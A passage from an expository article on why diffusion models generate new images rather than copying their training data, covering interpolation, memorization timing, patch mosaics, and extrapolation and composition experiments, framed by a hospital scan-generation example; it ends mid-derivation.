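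A modest change in smoothness is enough to make the generator mostly copy instead of mostly filling the gap. If the network can reach a slope of 2, every halving of the noise level doubles $z$ in the middle of the ramp, which drives most paths out to the ends. If sampling stops at noise level 0.01, only about 0.3% of the paths finish between −0.5 and 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues attribute novelty in real diffusion models to this kind of smoothing. They argue that at low noise, a network spreads the weights over several nearby training images, so the sample ends up somewhere among them. They also smooth the weights deliberately with a "temperature" that keeps any single image from dominating, and report that this reduces copying without hurting image quality. Too high a temperature gives weight to distant images and makes the sample unrealistic.

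Whether a point in the gap is a good sample depends on what the numbers represent. If −1 and +1 represent tumors of 10 and 14 mm, then 0 is a 12 mm tumor, which is new and valid. If they represent tumors in the left and right lobes, then 0 could be the blurred liver with two half-strength tumors. The loss and the smooth curve are the same in both cases.

### When the point in between is wrong

Aithal, Maini and colleagues studied new but invalid samples in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024). They use "mode interpolation" to mean generating samples in the empty space between two modes, which are clusters where the data are dense. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from a distribution with three narrow humps, centered at 1, 2 and 3 with a width of 0.05, and then generated 100 million numbers. A small share fell between the humps,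 where the true density is practically zero and the training set had no examples.

The share of samples that fell between the humps shrank with more training data or more sampling steps. Moving the third hump from 3 to 4 widened the gap, and far fewer samples fell into it. In two dimensions, with 25 humps on a square grid, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbors. In the most informative test, the exact score of the three humps replaced the network and the sampler stayed the same. The stray samples disappeared, so the network's smooth approximation of a function with sharp jumps had caused them.

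Images are harder to analyze because the interpolation need not happen pixel by pixel. Aithal and colleagues made small black-and-white images with three columns, in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appeared in its own column half the time. No training image had the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. In the network's internal representation, images with two squares lay between images with one square at the top and images with one at the bottom.

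They then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had missing or extra fingers. Of the generated images they labeled by eye to test a detector, 88 had five fingers and 40 had some other number. The evidence for mode interpolation is weaker here because nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands. The exact-score test is therefore impossible, and the argument rests on the resemblance between a sixth finger and a second square.

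When the sampling path is in a gap, the estimate of the clean image keeps changing late in sampling, and the detector uses this to identify invalid samples. On the number and shape data, it removed about 95% of the invalid samples and kept at least 95% of the valid ones. On hands, it removed 80% of the invalid samples and kept 81% of the valid ones. This kind of detector is useful for catching blends but would not necessarily catch an error that the network makes consistently.

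### Too small a network, or too little training

Smoothing explains how a network can avoid copying, but not why real networks stay smooth. One possible explanation is that they are too small to copy their data sets. *Provable Separations* constructs one network that approximates the ideal copying denoiser and another that approximates the population's score. The first network's size grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, while the second's does not depend on that number. This suggests that a fixed network would eventually be too small to copy a growing data set. However, the theorem only gives sufficient sizes, so it does not rule out a smaller network that copies. In the paper's experiments on artificial clustered data, larger networks copied more and larger data sets led to less copying, as this explanation predicts.

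But networks with ample capacity also produce new images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel color photographs. Even the largest training set contains only about 50 million pixel values, a tenth of the number of parameters. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

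Early in training, the networks produced no copies. The losses on training images and held-out images fell together, then separated, and copies began to appear at about that point. By the end of training, the networks trained on the smaller sets produced up to 100% copies, while the one trained on 16,384 images produced 1%. When Favero and colleagues stopped training that network as the losses separated, it produced no copies and reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 5.4. FID compares two sets of images by the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from them, and lower is better.

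The number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same relationship in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, using a network of 4 million parameters and 128 to 32,768 grayscale images of celebrities' faces. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps regardless of data set size, while copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. That is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. If the same rate held for 100 million images, copying would begin after 30 billion steps, far beyond any normal training run.

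Memorization starts later in training on larger data sets, and not only because the network sees each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole data set at every step, so that after the same number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The onset of memorization still grew in proportion to the size of the data set.

Favero and colleagues offer an explanation based on how gradient descent learns different parts of a function at different speeds. The ideal denoiser can be split into two parts:

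1. A smooth part reflects the population. It matters for noisy versions of all training images, so the network learns it at a speed that does not depend on how many images there are.
2. A sharp part pulls toward individual images. At low noise, the pull toward one image matters only near that image, and only a fraction $1/n$ of the noisy training inputs fall there. The signal for learning this pull is therefore weaker by a factor of $n$, and learning it takes about $n$ times as long.

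They prove a version of this for a simplified class of models. Bonnaire and colleagues get the same two time scales from a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns.

The role of repetition is not entirely settled. In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 experiments, the number of training steps before copying began was inversely proportional to the batch size, the number of images used in each step. Combined with the linear law, this means that copying began after a fixed number of passes through the data, as the repetition account predicts. But Favero and colleagues report that the onset of copying hardly changes between small batches and the full data set. Marion and Wu tested only batches of 16 to 128 images, so the two findings may hold for different ranges of batch size.

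The delay before copying does not guarantee good samples. Favero and colleagues trained models on sentences from artificial grammars, whose rules operate at several levels, from neighboring symbols up to the whole sentence. One grammar took about 4,000 examples to learn. A model trained on 16,384 examples produced new valid sentences long before it began copying, while one trained on 256 produced valid sentences only once it was copying. For a deeper grammar that needed about 10,000 examples, a model trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels but never the top two, so its new sentences made sense locally but not as a whole.

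In a related experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs and gave both the same starting noise. Before they began copying their training images, the networks generated nearly identical faces. The sets did not overlap, so the faces reflected features that both sets shared. Some of the faces were malformed. The hospital's equivalent would be a generator that had learned the texture of liver tissue from 1,000 scans but not how the organs fit together.

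The delay also has exceptions. Well-known commercial image generators have reproduced some of their training images. According to Zhou and colleagues, the copied images are typically duplicated in the data set or very different from all the others. An unusual patient's scan would be in the second group.

### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli attribute novelty to the network's architecture. Many diffusion models are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The estimate for a pixel therefore depends only on the patch around it, a property called locality. Shifting the input also shifts the output by the same amount, a property called equivariance, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

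Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these two constraints. Its formula resembles the one for $D^*$, but each pixel has its own weights. For each pixel, the denoiser compares the surrounding patch with patches from every position in every training image, then averages the central pixels of those patches, weighted by how well each patch matches. Distant parts of a generated image can therefore come from different training images. The result is a patch mosaic, in which each pixel equals the center of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

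Their simplest example is a training set with one all-black image and one all-white image. The ideal denoiser can return only those two images. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local version can return any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority color of its patch, such as any pattern of stripes at least two pixels wide. The number of images that meet this condition grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

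The theory can be tested image by image, because its formula turns a given starting noise into a specific picture without any training. Only the patch size, which starts large and shrinks as the noise level falls, comes from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli compared the predicted pictures with the output of trained convolutional networks on four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. The median $r^2$ was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each collection, where 1 would be a perfect match. Results for individual architectures ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

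The theory also reproduces the networks' errors. Networks trained on pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves, and the formula predicted many of the same garments. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about 5 pixels across, so whether a region becomes a trouser leg cannot depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere. This is an alternative to mode interpolation as an explanation of six-fingered hands, though both could contribute, because in both the network cannot represent the ideal denoiser.

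Most large image generators also use attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part. For a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal copying denoiser. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, for example by separating a foreground from a smooth background. Patch mosaics therefore explain the samples of small convolutional networks almost completely, but only partly explain those of the systems people use.

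### Leaving the region that training covers

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, question whether networks fall short of the ideal denoiser everywhere, since training uses only a small part of the space of noisy images. A vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large. For a scan with 4,096 pixels and noise level 1, the noise almost always moves the scan a distance of about 64, give or take 1 or 2. The noisy versions of a scan therefore form a thin shell around it. Except at high noise, the shells of different scans do not overlap, and within a shell the ideal denoiser returns the scan at the center.

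They tested what networks do inside and outside the shells, using models trained on ImageNet:

- They tracked a large transformer-based model during sampling and measured the distance to the best-fitting shell. For noisy training images, the distance to the central image matches the radius of the shell. For images in the process of generation, it exceeded the radius after the first few steps and kept growing relative to it.
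- They compared four model sizes. Larger models were closer to the ideal denoiser inside the shells but further from it outside.
- They added noise to training images and had the large model remove it. Except at the highest noise levels, it recovered the original image, so the model had memorized its training images in this sense even though it generates new ones from pure noise.
- They trained networks to match the ideal denoiser of a small set of images, but varied where the training took place. With shells around that small set only, the networks generated new images. With shells around a much larger set and the same target function, they generated copies. This happened with every architecture they tried.

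The last experiment shows that a network fails to copy partly because its training does not cover the whole space. Training does not determine the network's output between the shells, so the network computes some other function there. When training covers more of the space, the network learns the copying function there too. Song and colleagues say it remains unclear why the function that the network otherwise computes between the shells works well. Architecture seems to matter. At the same training loss, networks with more convolution gave better images than transformers, although transformers reached a lower loss for the same amount of computation.

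Song and colleagues call the behavior outside the shells extrapolation. This is extrapolation in the space of noisy inputs, and it is little evidence of whether the finished image is of a new kind. Suppose next month's ordinary scan of a 12 mm tumor differs from the nearest archived scan by a distance $a$. After noise is added, it is about $\sqrt{s^2 d + a^2}$ from that scan, while the shell has radius $s\sqrt{d}$. Once the noise is small compared with the difference between patients, the noisy new scan is outside every shell. A generator therefore has to leave the shells to produce any new scan, even one from its own training distribution. Song and colleagues also say that this extrapolation corresponds geometrically to interpolating among the training images. A path that leaves the shells may end at a new 12 mm tumor, but nothing in the experiments indicates that it would end at a 30 mm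 one.

### Copies that distance measures miss

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled why large diffusion models don't copy: training stops long before copying would begin, and that point comes later as the data set grows. They think the open question is what a network learns before then, and how its output comes to be both new and accurate. Their own experiments show how hard this is to measure.

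They trained networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. During training they recorded the share of copies, the FID and a second distance between sets of images. They computed both distances twice, once against the training images and once against held-out test images. In supervised learning, a model that performs much better on its training data than on test data is overfitting. Here the two versions of each distance were nearly identical throughout, even while the output turned from new images into copies. The reason is the triangle inequality. If $G$ is the set of generated images, then for any proper distance $d$,

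$$\big|\,d(G, \text{train}) - d(G, \text{test})\,\big| \;\le\; d(\text{train}, \text{test}).$$

The training and test images come from the same source, so the right-hand side is small, and the left-hand side must be too. A hospital that compared synthetic scans with held-out real ones in this way would give an excellent score to a generator that only reproduced its training scans.

Copying can still affect these distances indirectly. Favero and colleagues measured FID against all of CIFAR-10, which is much larger than their training subsets, and it worsened after copying began because the output had become less diverse. But a worsening FID is not a reliable sign of copying. In Marion and Wu's experiments, both distances improved, worsened and then improved again, whether measured against training or test images. They could not explain this unexpected pattern and did not see it in similar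 experiments on ImageNet. The denoising loss on held-out images shows when copying begins, but it is a poor guide to how good the images look.

Their experiments also show that the ratio of network size to data size does not fully predict the results. More data delayed copying and raised the peak image quality that a network reached before copying began. Larger networks also reached higher peak quality, but they started copying sooner. Smaller batches and higher learning rates improved image quality too.

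A generator can also favor its training data without copying any of it. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) call this structural memorization. They measured how much better a network removes noise from training images than from unseen ones. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller data sets.

One study placed training points around a circle and calculated the ideal denoiser for a slightly blurred version of them. With little blur, the denoiser pulled its inputs sharply toward individual training points and denoised those points better than unseen points halfway between them. More blur or more training points made the pull smoother and reduced this difference.

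Kaiser and Kollmann then examined images partway through generation on ImageNet. The model's estimates of the finished images resembled training images more than unseen images of the same class, according to a separate image-recognition network. Longer training increased the resemblance to both, but widened the difference. Dividing CIFAR-10 into more, narrower classes and telling the network the class also widened the gap in denoising. In a hospital, a request for one rare diagnosis works like a very narrow class, since few scans match it. Kaiser and Kollmann conclude that no single measure fully captures memorization.

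GANs and language models have no denoiser, but their objectives also favor copying. A discriminator that could recognize all 1,000 training scans would classify everything else as generated and push the generator toward those scans, so novelty depends on the discriminator being unable to do this. The generator is also a continuous function of its random numbers. If some inputs give a tumor in the left lobe and others a tumor in the right, the inputs in between must give something in between, much as on the smooth ramp from −1 to +1. For an autoregressive language model, the exact minimizer of the objective is a table that gives each next token a probability equal to the share of times it followed the same text in training. Most long passages occur only once, so the table would continue them word for word, and it has no entry for a passage that never occurred. A network uses the same parameters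 for all passages, so it tends to continue similar passages in similar ways, which lets it continue text it has never seen. The timing law may hold for these models too, but the direct evidence is for diffusion. Favero and colleagues found it in a text model with 165 million parameters, but that model fills in masked characters rather than writing from left to right.

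## Values between and beyond those seen in training

Someone at the hospital will eventually want a specific scan, such as a liver with a tumor 12 mm or 30 mm across. The diffusion models described so far take only noise as input, so users can't choose what they generate. To let users choose, a generator needs the requested value as a second input.

### How a request reaches the network

A conditional diffusion model trains on pairs, in which each scan $x_i$ comes with its tumor diameter $c_i$. The denoiser becomes $D(z, s, c)$, and the loss is still the average squared error. The function with the lowest loss again averages the training scans, but only those whose diameter equals the request:

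$$D^*(z,s,c) = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} w_i(z)\,x_i,$$

with weights that add up to 1 over those scans. If no scan shows a 12 mm tumor, the sum for $c = 12$ is empty, and it is just as empty for $c = 30$. The loss puts no constraint on the output for either request. What the network draws there depends on how its response to the training values carries over to other values.

The models of Sethi and colleagues use a transformer, which cuts the image into small patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and connects the tokens through attention. The requested value is added as a token at the front of the sequence.

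To test whether a model can produce values it wasn't trained on, experimenters need to control the range of values in its training data. A commercial image generator might draw a circle of any requested size because its training images from the web include circles of that size, and outsiders can't check whether they do. Sethi and colleagues therefore rendered their own images and trained small models on them from scratch.

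### Circles, arrows and counts

They trained separate models for four attributes: the radius of a circle, its position, the direction of an arrow and the number of circles. Each model trained on 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. A simple image-processing program measured 20 generated images for each requested value. For comparison, they scored a rule that always returns the nearest training value. Its scores are in brackets.

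| Attribute | Training values | Requests beyond them | An image passes if | Accuracy between training values | Accuracy beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius 5 to 20 pixels, in whole pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | It overlaps the correct circle by at least 90% | 96.8% (about 70%) | 51.5% (7.1%) |
| Position | 1,024 points in a central square | 320 points at least 4 pixels outside the square | Its center is within 2 pixels | 97.4% (100%) | 29.7% (0%) |
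| Rotation | Every whole degree from 45° to 315° | The remaining whole degrees | It is within 5° | 100% (100%) | 68.0% (11.2%) |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | The number is exact | No values to test | 52.5% (0%) |

On the training values themselves, every model scored 100%.

For values between those seen in training, only the size result shows that the network does more than return a neighboring value. The network scores 96.8%, against about 70% for the nearest-value rule. The position and angle results don't show this, because the nearest-value rule also passes every one of those tests. The training positions are only about one pixel apart, and the training angles one degree apart.

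Accuracy beyond the training range depends on how far the requested values are from it. For size, every model succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above, so stopping the test at 24 would have given a much higher score. The four attributes are easier to compare at equal distances from the range, measured as a fraction of its width. Up to a sixth of the width beyond the range, accuracy was 100% for size, 68.0% for rotation and 29.7% for position, while count has no value that close.

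The limits also depend on the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 worked from 5 to 18, and one trained on radii from 11 to 26 worked from 7 to at least 32. Nobody has shown that tumors behave like circles. If they do, the hospital's generator might produce a 24 mm tumor but not a 30 mm one.

When asked for values outside its training range, the network moves past the edge of its data toward the request, but not far enough. Circles larger than those in training turn squarish, and circles requested far from the center end up closer to it, sometimes with a stray fragment alongside. A model trained on images with 2 to 7 circles drew 1 to 3 when asked for none. Still, at every out-of-range radius except 1 pixel, the generated circle was closer to the request than the nearest training circle was.

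The most worrying result for anyone who wants to rely on such a model is that tests within the training range may not show how it will perform outside it. In an experiment on rotation, Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on the same data with the same schedule, changing only the random seed. Within the training range, all ten had errors of about 0.3°. Outside it, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three collapsed near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range, with average errors above 40°. A hospital would therefore have to check images generated for 30 mm requests against real scans of 30 mm tumors, which it doesn't have.

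Training on 80,000 images instead of 10,000, for a similar number of steps, raised size accuracy from 77.6% to 80.4% on an easier set of out-of-range requests, which is within the variation between seeds. A model with 306 million parameters instead of 22 million was no better on size (44.5%) or rotation (62.0%). It averaged higher on position and count, but its results varied widely between training runs.

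### The code for the number

What did matter was how the number entered the network. A transformer cannot use "25 pixels" directly, so a preliminary step turns the number into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sethi and colleagues compared several embeddings while keeping the rest of the setup the same:

| Embedding of the requested value | Size, beyond the range | Rotation, beyond the range |
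|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51.5% | 68.0% |
| Rotary | 9.9% | 38.1% |
| Sinusoidal | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| A sentence stating the value, passed through a text encoder | 0.0% | 8.4% |

The linear embedding multiplies the value $v$ by a learned list of weights and adds a constant, $\mathbf{w}v + \mathbf{b}$, before passing the result to a small network. As the radius grows, the embedding moves along a straight line, so a radius of 25 lies further along the same line as radii from 5 to 20. What the network has learned about moving along that line may therefore still apply at 25.

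The sinusoidal embedding, a standard way to mark the positions of words in a text, consists of sines and cosines of $v$ at 128 frequencies. The fastest components repeat every $2\pi$, or about 6.3 pixels, so they are nearly the same for a radius of 26.3 as for one of 20, while the slow components are slightly past their training values. This combination never occurred in training, which probably explains much of the failure. The score of 7.1% equals that of the nearest-value rule. The rotary embedding also uses sines and cosines and has the same weakness.

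For angles, the linear embedding starts from the pair $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$ instead of the number of degrees. The pair is the same for 0° and 360°, so the training angles form an arc covering three quarters of a circle. Every missing angle lies in the gap between the two ends of the arc, at most 45° from one of them. An angle of 0°, which is outside the training range in degrees, is therefore between training values on the circle.

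The network still has to extrapolate in the cosine coordinate, which may be why the failures cluster near 0°. The largest cosine in the training data is about 0.71, at 45° and 315°, while the cosine of 0° is 1. Out-of-range accuracy also depends on having dense training angles. With one angle every 30° instead of every degree, it fell to 14.7%, although that model could draw all its training angles.

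The designers built in the assumption that angles wrap around. Training arrows between 45° and 315° do not show that 359° comes just before 0°. The same range of numbers could describe a quantity that never wraps around, such as temperature, and a network with a periodic embedding would then make systematic errors. When Sethi and colleagues varied position and rotation together, they used an embedding without the wraparound and only four training angles, and the network drew nearly every arrow requested at an unseen angle at the nearest training angle instead.

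A linear embedding also builds in the assumption that larger values continue the trend of smaller ones. This is right for circles, because a circle of radius 30 is just a bigger circle. It would be wrong for tumors if those above 25 mm tended to have dead tissue at the center, and the scans in the archive would not reveal the error.

The last row of the table matters most in practice, since most people ask for images in words. When the radius was given in a sentence, the model still drew every training radius correctly, but accuracy on the radii in between fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, far below that of the nearest-value rule. The text encoder apparently does not always place "radius 12.5" between "radius 12" and "radius 13".

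Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein, a small open model from 2026. The prompts described red circles or an arrow on a white background. None of the models did better than chance at matching the requested size. When the requested diameter grew by 10 pixels, the measured diameter grew by less than 1. FLUX.2 klein did much better on position (89.4%) and arrow direction (74.4%), and its 58.0% on counting was the best of the eight. The size task hardly requires extrapolation, because images from the web surely include both large and small circles. The models can draw these sizes, but the prompt barely controls which one appears.

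### Steering toward the middle

In the size experiment, the missing radii were only half a pixel from their neighbors. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence for interpolation in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*. They trained a diffusion model on celebrity photographs with either a clear smile or clearly no smile. To exclude faint smiles, they kept only pictures that five separately trained classifiers all sorted with confidence.

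Left to itself, the model generated almost only faces with a clear smile or none. To get mild smiles, Deschenaux and colleagues changed the sampling and left the diffusion model as it was. In classifier guidance, a second network estimates the probability $q$ that a noisy image shows a smile, and each sampling step adds the gradient of $\log q$ to the score, which pushes the image toward smiling. They pushed toward smiling and not smiling at once, with equal strength $\lambda$. The two pushes add up to

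$$\lambda\,\nabla \log q + \lambda\,\nabla \log(1-q) = \lambda\,(1-2q)\,\nabla \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The sum pushes samples toward a smile when $q$ is below one half and away from one when $q$ is above it. It is zero only where the classifier gives smiling and not smiling equal probability, so samples collect in the middle. This method cannot extrapolate because it pushes any image near an extreme back toward the middle.

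A separate classifier then scored 10,000 samples, and the scores were spread much more evenly from "no smile" to "smile" than without steering. The method also worked for age and for blond versus black hair. But a score of 0.5 can mean either a slight smile or an image the classifier can't classify reliably, and the filter could have left some mild smiles in the training data.

A synthetic test avoids both problems. Every training image showed one small white circle on a black background, always in the left or right fifth of the picture. With the same two-way steering, 78% of the generated circles were in the middle three fifths, where no training image had a circle. About 4% of the generated images had either no circle or two circles.

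So the network could generate values across a gap covering 60% of the range, but ordinary sampling didn't produce them. Steering struggled with objects rotating in three dimensions and couldn't reliably hit a narrow range of values. The middle can also be ambiguous, since a face between blond and black hair could have brown hair or hair that is half blond and half black. Deschenaux and colleagues left open whether the model could extrapolate. In a preliminary test they generated faces with green lips, which the diffusion model had never trained on, but only by steering with a classifier trained on synthetic examples, so the information about green lips came from outside the diffusion model's data.

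### Video models and the laws of motion

Physical laws offer a harder test because they determine the right answer even for values nobody has recorded. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated clips of moving balls. A model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine each ball's speed, and generated the rest. In the simplest clips, a single ball moved at constant speed, so the model only had to keep it moving at that speed.

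A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012 in the ball's speed when the ball's speed and size were within the training range, barely more than the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on correct clips. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error, which was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 for a mid-sized model trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

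Kang and colleagues then removed the middle of the range and trained on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball moving at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down toward a training speed. When they narrowed the gap or put back a few middle speeds, the model reproduced most unseen speeds correctly. In clips of two colliding balls, they left out blocks of speed combinations. Errors stayed small for blocks surrounded by training combinations and grew large outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is a useful guide here because only two numbers vary.

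They attributed the failures to imitation of the nearest training case. Two experiments support this:

- They trained one model on fast balls moving right and another on the same clips plus mirror images, in which the balls move left. With a slow ball moving right in the first frames, the second model sometimes reversed its direction. Among the training clips, a fast ball moving left was apparently a close enough match.
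- They trained a model on red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square right after the given frames, and it turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Similar contests between other attributes gave the order color, size, speed, shape, with shape giving way most easily.

These were small models trained only on cartoon clips. By 2026, researchers were testing much larger video models pretrained on real footage. In two of those tests, requesting a value often had little effect on the output, even when the value was ordinary.

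In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave three open video models a first frame and a prompt naming the physics, then measured the resulting motion. With one random seed, CogVideoX produced a fall at about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15 m/s². With another seed, it produced about 7.1 m/s² for the same requests. The starting noise determined the outcome, so the model was not simply returning a single default value or the nearest training case. The evidence is limited because in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and parameter, no clip contained motion they could measure. The models were also older, and the scenes were simple drawings unlike most of their training footage.

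Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, tested ten models, including some from 2026, on realistic scenes of household objects. They inferred gravity, friction and initial speed from each video by finding the simulation that matched it best. Even the best model, MiniMax-H3, was off by 73.5% on gravity, compared with 3.6% when they applied the same method to correct videos. When prompted for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², it generated motion that matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s².

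Training on simulated videos with known values reduced one model's errors on types of interaction left out of that training. Its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, and its speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. The better versions received the requested values through a numerical encoder as well as in the text, but Li, Zhang and colleagues did not separate the encoder's effect from that of the extra training. The new interaction types used familiar objects and parameter ranges, so the improvement was in following requests within those ranges.

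According to the survey *World Models* (2026), video models capture regularities consistent with physics, such as objects falling downward, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

Results from November 2026 complicate the nearest-case explanation. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a hanging ceiling lamp swinging during an earthquake. The pendulum lengths in training ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 m. The length determines the time of one full swing, roughly $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, or 1.8 to 2.5 seconds over that range. The training objective did not include this law.

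They then tested lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 m and calculated the length implied by each lamp's generated motion. For three of the six models, this length was always outside the training range on the correct side. The best model, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths differed from the test lengths by 14% to 17%. Without this extra training, the same version of Wan had a gravity error of 88.9% in the *PhysResponse* test.

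The models took the lamp's length from the image, although they also received it as a number. When Li, Wang and colleagues supplied a wrong number, the lamp still swung at the rate that matched its image. The longer lamp was also only moderately outside the training range, exceeding it by about 36% of the range's width. In the experiments of Sethi and colleagues, generating circles worked up to 27% beyond the range and failed from 47%.

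Pretraining seems to have made the difference. Two models trained from scratch on the same lamp clips fitted new cases within the range about twice as accurately as Wan, but they extrapolated in length in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. Pretraining also makes the result hard to interpret, because the experimenters chose the range of the lamp clips but not that of the earlier footage, which probably included long pendulums. None of the six models could produce a normal swing before the extra training, so the earlier footage alone had not taught them the task. Still, the experiment cannot show whether Wan applied the pendulum law beyond 1.51 m or drew on longer pendulums it had already trained on.

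## New combinations of familiar features

The hospital's archive has 18 mm tumors and tumors in the left lobe, but no 18 mm tumor in the left lobe. To generate one, a network has to combine a size and a location that its training data show only separately. This differs from generating a 30 mm tumor, which requires extrapolating beyond the largest size in the data.

Most of what a generator can add to its data is new combinations of familiar features. If an image has $k$ features and each can take $m$ values, there are $km$ values to learn but $m^k$ combinations. With ten features and five values each, there are 50 values and $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A thousand scans can include every value many times and still contain only about one in 10,000 of the combinations. Even an ordinary new scan is almost certainly a new combination of familiar features.

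### From four kinds of image to eight

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, giving eight possible combinations. They trained a diffusion model on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one feature, with three numbers encoding each image's shape, size and color. The model learned to generate the other four combinations too, which Okawa and colleagues describe as the first perfect compositional generalization on a synthetic vision problem.

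Kinds that differ from large red circles in two features appeared after roughly 20 passes through the training data. The small blue triangle, which differs in all three, appeared suddenly at around 40. The change was sudden because an image is right only if all its features are right, so the probabilities for each feature multiply. If the model gets each of three features right 60% of the time, independently, it gets the whole image right 22% of the time. At 95% per feature, it gets the whole image right 86% of the time. In this experiment the model learned color later than shape and size, which delayed the missing combination.

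Whether a model can combine familiar features depends heavily on which combinations it was trained on. Okawa and colleagues trained another model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. This set includes every size, color and shape, but its only small objects are triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and adding small circles overwrote what the model had learned about other combinations.

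### How many pairings a network needs

Sethi and colleagues tested pairs of features with the same kind of synthetic drawings they used for single values. They combined four shapes with eight colors to make 32 pairs, then trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of them. Each training set had about 15,000 images, so sets with more pairs had fewer images of each. An image counted as correct only if both its shape and color were right. Accuracy on the pairs left out of training was 38% with 8 training pairs, 90% with 16 and 100% with 24. Adding more images of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy.

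They repeated the experiment with up to eight shapes and 16 colors. Accuracy on held-out pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colors on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% in every setting with six or more. With few pairings, accuracy varied a lot between training runs. For four shapes with two colors per shape, the standard deviation across three runs was as large as the average. The total number of pairs predicted accuracy almost as well as the number of colors per shape, and 12 settings are too few to separate the two.

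Other pairs of features mostly follow the same pattern. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairings of values that are all within the training range.

| Pair | Feature scored | Trained on 25% of pairings | Trained on 75% of pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and count | Count | 38.2% | 97.4% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 100% |
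| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 10.0% |

In these runs the number of images also grew with the number of pairings, so only the experiment with a fixed total shows that variety matters, rather than the number of images. The failure for shape and count is partly due to spacing. The training objects sit in a row with small gaps, and in 79% of the generated images neighboring objects touched and merged into a blob that matches no shape.

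A combination can also fail when one of its values is out of range. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on size, position, shape and color together, and it scored 100% on unseen combinations of familiar values. For positions beyond the training range, position accuracy fell to 0%. Shape accuracy also fell, to 32.0%, although every requested shape was familiar. Size accuracy fell to 79.5%, and color accuracy stayed at 100%. Out-of-range sizes did not cause similar losses in the other features. These results come from a single model, but two runs without color also lost shape accuracy, which fell to 20.4% and 59.9%. A hospital that requests a tumor in an unusual place can't assume that only the place will be wrong.

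### The product rule

In all these experiments, one network receives the whole combination as a request. Another method uses a separate score for each feature and combines the scores during sampling, so no network receives the missing pair as a request.

Let $a$ mean that the tumor is large, $b$ that it is in the left lobe, and $x$ the scan. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a,b) = \frac{p(a,b \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(a,b)}.$$

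Now assume that $a$ and $b$ are independent given the scan, so $p(a,b\mid x) = p(a \mid x)\,p(b \mid x)$. This is a mild assumption if both can be read off the image: a radiologist looking at a scan learns nothing more about the lobe from being told the size. Applying Bayes' rule to each factor, $p(a\mid x) = p(x\mid a)\,p(a)/p(x)$, gives

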